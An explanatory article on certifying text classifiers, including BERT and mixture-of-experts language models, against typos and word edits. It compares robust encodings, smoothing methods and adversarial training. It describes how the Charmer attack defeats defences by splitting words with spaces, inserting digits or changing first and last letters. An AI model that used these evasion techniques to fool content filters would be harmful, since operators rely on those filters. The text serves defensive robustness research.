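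A word edit can replace a word with any other word, so an adversary who may edit all n words can turn any text into any other text of the same length. Only a constant classifier withstands that. The certificate does not account for "misreable" being much closer to "miserable" than to "wonderful".

Counting letters instead of words hardly helps. In a review of ten five-letter words, ED1 allows up to 20 Levenshtein edits, because each word can have one swap, which counts as two edits. Certifying a radius of 20 requires deleting at least 96.6% of the characters, which would leave about two of the review's 59 characters.

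### Large language models

Randomised smoothing is the only approach described here that has been practical for large language models, because it does not depend on a model's size or design. The existing methods mostly hide words instead of deleting them. RanMASK (2023) replaces randomly chosen words with a mask marker and takes a vote over the resulting predictions. SelfDenoise (2024) also has the language model repair the masked text before classifying it. Both keep the number of words fixed, so their certificates cover replacements but not insertions or deletions. Huang and colleagues found that *CERT-ED* certified up to 10¹⁰ times as many texts as RanMASK on SatNews at the same accuracy.

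The latest work concerns mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. In *CertMoE*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that altering the input changed which experts were chosen for more than half of the tokens in two such models. They then attacked texts that the existing methods had certified. On SST-2, the attacks changed the model's answer within the supposedly safe region for more than 30% of the certificates.

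CertMoE adds a check on the router. It first certifies that the experts chosen for any permitted version of the text come from a limited pool. Then it restricts the model to that pool, certifies the restricted model's answer by smoothing, and combines the two guarantees. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on three models and two classification tasks, this reduced the share of broken certificates, in some cases from more than 30% to zero. A certificate takes about twice as long to compute as before.

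Wang and colleagues' explanation for the failures, that the choice of experts changes between texts, is doubtful. The proof behind smoothing holds for any fixed function from texts to labels, however the model computes it, including one that uses a router to pick different experts for different texts. If more than 30% of certificates fail at a high stated confidence, the cause is probably something else. For example, the attacks may have targeted the original model instead of the vote, or the model's answer may have depended on other texts processed at the same time.

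CertMoE covers only token replacements. If the tokens are subwords, a typo that splits one subword into three falls outside its certificate. Deleting whole words, as in *CERT-ED*, would avoid this problem, but each certificate would take thousands of queries. This approach should work with any language model, including one available only through a paid service.

### The guarantees compared

The table compares these methods with the exact calculation for robust encodings (RobEn).

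| Method | Result | Certainty | Edits covered | Budget | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobEn | Exact, except above 10,000 codes | Deterministic | Insertion, deletion, replacement or swap of inner letters | One per word, in every word | Any model behind the encoding |
| Interval bounds | Lower bound | Deterministic | Replacement by a keyboard neighbour or synonym | δ per sentence | Shallow convolutional networks |
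| LipsLev | Lower bound | Deterministic | Insertion, deletion or replacement of any character | k per sentence | Convolutional networks that read letters |
| RS-Del | Lower bound | Probabilistic | Insertion, deletion or replacement of bytes or letters | r per input | Any model, after smoothing |
| CERT-ED | Lower bound | Probabilistic | Insertion, deletion or replacement of whole words | r per text | Any model, after smoothing |
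| AdaptDel | Lower bound | Probabilistic | Insertion, deletion or replacement of tokens | r per text | Any model, after smoothing |
| CertMoE | Lower bound | Probabilistic | Replacement of tokens | d per text | Mixture-of-experts language models, after smoothing |

Percentages from different rows of this table are not comparable. On SST-2, RobEn has a robust accuracy of 80.7% with a typo in every word, while LipsLev certifies at most 18.69% with one edit per review. RobEn's figure is higher despite the extra typos because it uses BERT and an exact calculation, whereas LipsLev uses a much weaker classifier and a loose bound. LipsLev's attack surface also includes edits to outer letters and spaces, which RobEn's does not.

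Jones and colleagues make a comparison of this kind when they write that RobEn outperforms certified training on the smaller attack surface used for certified training. RobEn's robust accuracy of 80.7% covers one typo inside each word. The interval-trained network's 73.1% covers up to three replaced letters anywhere in the review, including edits that RobEn's surface excludes. RobEn's robust accuracy on the interval-trained network's surface is therefore unknown and could be lower than 73.1%.

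## What the guarantee does not cover

The robust accuracy that Jones and colleagues computed holds for one typo inside each word. It does not apply if the adversary changes a first letter, inserts a digit or splits a word with a space. In their 2024 paper, Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested the encoding against such changes with their attack, Charmer.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues used Charmer to attack BERT with agglomerative clusters, which had a standard accuracy of 83.94% on SST-2, and BERT behind a typo corrector, which had 88.53%. Charmer could make up to ten edits per review. In the strictest test it had to follow five rules. In later tests the researchers dropped one rule at a time and kept the other four. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

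| Rule dropped | Encoding | Corrector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 70.34 |
| Leave words of under four characters alone | 0.96 | 74.61 |
| Edit each word only once | 5.46 | 74.09 |
| Keep the last character | 71.72 | 93.91 |
| Keep the first character | 88.93 | 98.58 |
| Use only lowercase English letters | 98.09 | 99.22 |
| All five | 100.00 | 100.00 |

When the Charmer attack could change last letters, accuracy fell to about 24% for the encoded classifier (83.94% × 0.2828) and about 5% for the corrector (88.53% × 0.0609). When Charmer could use other characters, the encoded classifier got about 14 of the 872 reviews right, or about 1.6%.

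With no rules, the corrector seems to have been worse than no defence. Charmer needed an average of 1.28 edits to defeat it, compared with 1.47 for undefended BERT.

### The rule about short words

Dropping the rule about short words made no difference to the encoding, as one would expect from the guarantee. Jones and colleagues never excluded short words, although Abad Rocamora and colleagues attribute all five rules to both defences. Jones and colleagues' count for "the movie was miserable" includes altered versions of "the" and "was", so an attack on short words stays within the ED1 attack surface.

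The rate of 0.96% is also consistent with the exact figures. On SST-2, the encoded classifier of Jones and colleagues had a standard accuracy of 83.1% and a robust accuracy of 80.7%, so ED1 typos can overturn at most 2.9% of its correct answers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained their own classifier and used other test reviews, so their limit may differ slightly.

Results on another task show that Charmer does not find every error. On QNLI, where the classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question, dropping the same rule lowered Charmer's success rate from 1.05% to 0.79%, or from eight examples to six. Removing a restriction can't reduce the number of examples that can be successfully attacked, so Charmer must have missed at least two errors in the second test.

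### Why the other rules matter

Abad Rocamora and colleagues do not measure why each rule matters, but the design of the encoding suggests some explanations.

ED1 typos contain only letters. If the adversary puts a digit or a punctuation mark inside "charming", the result is not a permitted typo of any ordinary word, so it gets the code OOV and BERT receives a mask instead of the word. One edit can therefore erase any word that matters to the answer. A capital letter would do the same if the encoder did not lowercase the text, but the test with Charmer probably didn't include capitals, because Charmer used only characters from the SST-2 data, which is in lower case.

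A space inside a word is even more harmful because it splits the word into two strings, which are encoded separately. In one successful attack, "affecting" became "aff ecting", which the encoding turned into "adolf eating". In another, "astounding" became "asto nding", which was encoded as "also nothing". A human reader would hardly notice some of these typos. Abad Rocamora and colleagues observe that both defences struggle most with spaces inside words.

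The encoding also fails when a typo changes a word's first or last letter. All words in a cluster share the same first and last letters, so a string with a new first letter can't get the original word's code. It gets either OOV or the code of an unrelated word.

Changing the first letter was more harmful than changing the last on all four tasks in the study, possibly because a new first letter more often produces another common word. For example, changing the first letter of "bold" can produce "cold", "fold", "gold", "hold", "sold" or "told", but changing the last letter produces little besides "bolt".

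The encoding also leaves BERT with less information. In a review that begins "allows us to hope that nolan is poised", the encoding turned "hope" into "he" and "major career" into "mother center". Replacing one letter of "nolan" with a space then changed BERT's prediction. Because the encoding merges so many words, BERT probably relies heavily on the few that remain clear.

The 5.46% success rate for repeated edits is surprisingly low. Two extra letters can turn "miserable" into "misxerxable", which is not one edit away from any ordinary word and so should become OOV. An adversary who is allowed to edit a word twice should be able to erase it, just as with a digit.

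This may be because Charmer searches one edit at a time. The first extra letter usually leaves the code unchanged, so the search has no basis for choosing which word to edit again. A search that tried pairs of edits within a word would probably succeed much more often. The 5.46% is therefore weak evidence that the encoding withstands repeated typos.

### The other tasks

Abad Rocamora and colleagues repeated the test on three tasks with pairs of texts, where Charmer could alter only one text in each pair. The table gives the encoding's results as percentages.

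| | RTE | MNLI | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 48.74 | 68.44 | 76.20 |
| Success rate with all five rules | 2.96 | 2.93 | 1.05 |
| Last character may change | 44.44 | 75.26 | 54.99 |
| First character may change | 47.41 | 82.87 | 67.32 |
| Other characters allowed | 57.04 | 96.63 | 94.62 |
| No rules | 65.93 | 100.00 | 98.56 |

The pattern is the same, but the success rates on RTE are lower. The lower rates do not mean that the RTE classifier is better protected, because its standard accuracy is below 50%. As Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out, a classifier that always gave the same answer would have an attack success rate of 0%.

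### Whether the attack broke the guarantee

Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that typo correctors and robust encodings create a false sense of robustness. They call the rules limiting an attacker's edits unrealistic because real attackers need not follow them, and TextBugger, an attack from 2019, already inserted spaces. The rules are meant to keep each word readable, but a sentence can keep its meaning even if one word becomes unreadable. An adversary who wants to change the label of a whole review therefore doesn't need to keep every word readable.

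None of these attacks contradicts what Jones and colleagues proved. They stated their attack surface precisely, and the attacks with high success rates used sentences outside it. Within that surface, Charmer changed very few answers.

The corrector, by contrast, never had a guarantee. Charmer overturned 70.34% of the corrector's correct answers within all the rules, so the corrector had seemed robust partly because the attacks were weak. Calling both results a "false sense of robustness" hides this difference.

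But the criticism is valid in practice. A spam filter's operator can't make spammers preserve the first letter of every word. An operator who reads "80.7% robust accuracy against typos" as protection against misspelling in general will be badly misled, even though the figure is correct.

### Adversarial training as an alternative

Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider adversarial training more promising. They trained BERT five times, from different random starting points, on SST-2 reviews that Charmer had altered with one edit each. On average, this lowered Charmer's success rate at one edit from 64.02% to 20.34%, while standard accuracy fell from 92.43% to 87.20%. Accuracy under attack therefore rose from about 33% to about 69%.

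This is an improvement for an attack surface that includes outer letters, punctuation and spaces, and it lowers standard accuracy less than the encoding does. However, the test allowed only one edit per review, while the tests of the encoding allowed ten, so the 20.34% cannot be compared with the encoding's rates.

The 20.34% also comes from only one attack, the same one the classifier was trained against. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training protected well against the attack used in training but less well against others. In Abad Rocamora and colleagues' own test, TextFooler, an attack that replaces whole words, succeeded about 95% of the time with or without adversarial training.

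Checking every possible single edit would replace the 20.34% with an exact figure. An average review has about 214 places for an edit and the SST-2 data contains 55 different characters, so there are roughly 12,000 versions per review, or 10 million for all 872 reviews. At 1,000 predictions a second, the check would take about three hours per classifier. The exact success rate may well be close to 20.34%, because Charmer usually misses little at one edit, but only the full check would give a guaranteed figure.

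The two approaches could also be combined, because the exact calculation works for any classifier behind the encoding, including one trained on reviews in which an attack has erased some words. Such training might make erased words less harmful without weakening the guarantee for ED1 typos.

### Enlarging the attack surface

One remedy is to add the missing edits to the attack surface and rebuild the encoding, but this is practical only for some edits.

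Suppose the adversary may also edit the first and last letters. A word of n letters then has 52n + 26 versions instead of 52n − 78, provided no two adjacent letters are the same. "The movie was miserable" has

182 × 286 × 182 × 494 = 4,679,891,216

versions, about eleven times as many as before. This increase would not matter much in itself, since the exact calculation runs the classifier on codes rather than on every version.

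Many more words share a typo if their outer letters may change. "Good" and "god" share one even when those letters are fixed. When they may change, "god" and "bad" also share the typo "gad". This links "good" to "bad" through "god", so connected component encodings would give all three words the same code, and a sentiment classifier could hardly work with such an encoding.

Agglomerative clusters could keep "good" and "bad" apart, but they would be less stable. One edit can turn "bad" into "had", "sad", "bag" or "bed", and even "the" into "then", "them" or "they". If ten words in a sentence could each reach five codes, there would be almost ten million code sequences, far above Jones and colleagues' cap of 10,000.

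With connected components, average standard accuracy was 8.7 points lower for ED1 typos than for reordered inner letters. An encoding that also covered outer letters would almost certainly reduce it further.

A larger attack surface can also make robustness the wrong goal, because it can require the classifier to ignore differences in meaning. Changing one outer letter turns "it is not good" into "it is now good". A classifier that is robust to this edit must give both sentences the same label, even though their meanings are opposite. Inner edits can cause this problem too, but outer edits cause it more often because they turn more words into other real words.

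Each new attack surface also needs its own clusters and a newly fine-tuned BERT for each task. Jones and colleagues add that some attacks, such as adding whole sentences or changing the syntax, are harder to combine with encodings.

### Cleaning the text first

An operator can handle capitals and symbols more easily by cleaning the text before encoding it. Converting everything to lower case removes all attacks that use capitals, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues do this in their certification method, LipsLev. Lowercasing loses some distinctions, such as between "US" and "us", but the version of BERT that Jones and colleagues use ignores case anyway.

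A simple rule for symbols would delete every non-letter character from any word that contains letters. If the adversary inserts a digit into "movie" to make "mov7ie", the rule restores "movie". If the adversary replaces a letter to make "mo7ie", the rule produces "moie", which the ED1 surface already includes as "movie" with its "v" deleted.

For words made only of letters, the guarantee would therefore extend to one symbol inside each word without any new clusters. The cleaning handles each word separately, so the exact calculation would still work. The classifier would also have to train on cleaned text, and it could no longer distinguish "we're" from "were".

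Deleting symbols from the text before encoding it would not help when a typo changes a word's first or last letter. In an attack on undefended BERT, Charmer changed "charming" to "%harming". Deleting the symbol leaves "harming", a real word with almost the opposite tone, and the encoding would then treat the review as if its author had written "harming".

Deleting characters would not help with typos that use ordinary letters either. "Xharming" contains nothing to delete, and a rule that guessed the missing first letter would be a typo corrector and would make the usual mistakes of one.

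### Why spaces are harder

Typos that add or remove a space cause a more basic problem because they change the number of words. The possible sentences are then no longer all the combinations of each word's possible spellings, which is the product structure the exact calculation needs.

Splitting a word also creates new first and last letters. When "desperate" becomes "des perate", the first part ends in "s" and the second begins with "p". Every word in the cluster of "desperate" begins with "d" and ends with "e", so neither part can belong to it, and the encoding fails even though the letters and their order are unchanged.

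Deleting all spaces would make the text immune to changes in spacing, but the program would then have to find where each word begins. It would use neighbouring letters to do this, so a typo in one word could affect how it reads the next.

Repeating the calculation for every possible spacing is practical only if the number of added or removed spaces is limited. "The movie was miserable" has 20 letters and therefore 19 places where a space could go, which gives 2¹⁹ = 524,288 spacings before counting any other typos. With at most one space added or removed, there are only 20 spacings, including the original.

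*CERT-ED* and LipsLev cover changes to spaces, but only a few. The median *CERT-ED* certificate for AG-News or IMDB covers one split word and no other change.

### Checking a published claim

A few checks help to show what a claim of robustness to typos is worth.

1. Look for a full definition of the attack surface. It should list the permitted edits and characters, the protected letters and words, the limit per word and per sentence, and whether spaces may change. A worked example with a count helps to settle doubts about the definition, such as whether short words may change.

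2. Find out whether the figure is exact, an upper bound or a lower bound. The encoding's 80.7% on SST-2 is a computed robust accuracy, while the 20.34% for adversarial training comes from an attack. If a certificate is probabilistic, the claim should also give its confidence level.

3. See what happened to examples that took too long to check. Jones and colleagues count such examples as errors, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues give no figure for the exact check that they could not finish. Both are sound choices. Leaving difficult examples out of the average could make a classifier look more robust than it is.

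4. Compare the figure with standard accuracy and with the accuracy of always giving the most common label. On RTE, an attack success rate of 2.96% looks excellent until one sees that the classifier is right less than half the time on unaltered text.

5. Test the classifier just outside the stated surface. For an encoding like this one, that means changing a first letter, adding a digit, splitting a word and editing the same word twice. A failure there does not disprove the guarantee, but it tells the operator which attacks need another defence. If the classifier passes, the result is still only an attack accuracy for the larger surface.
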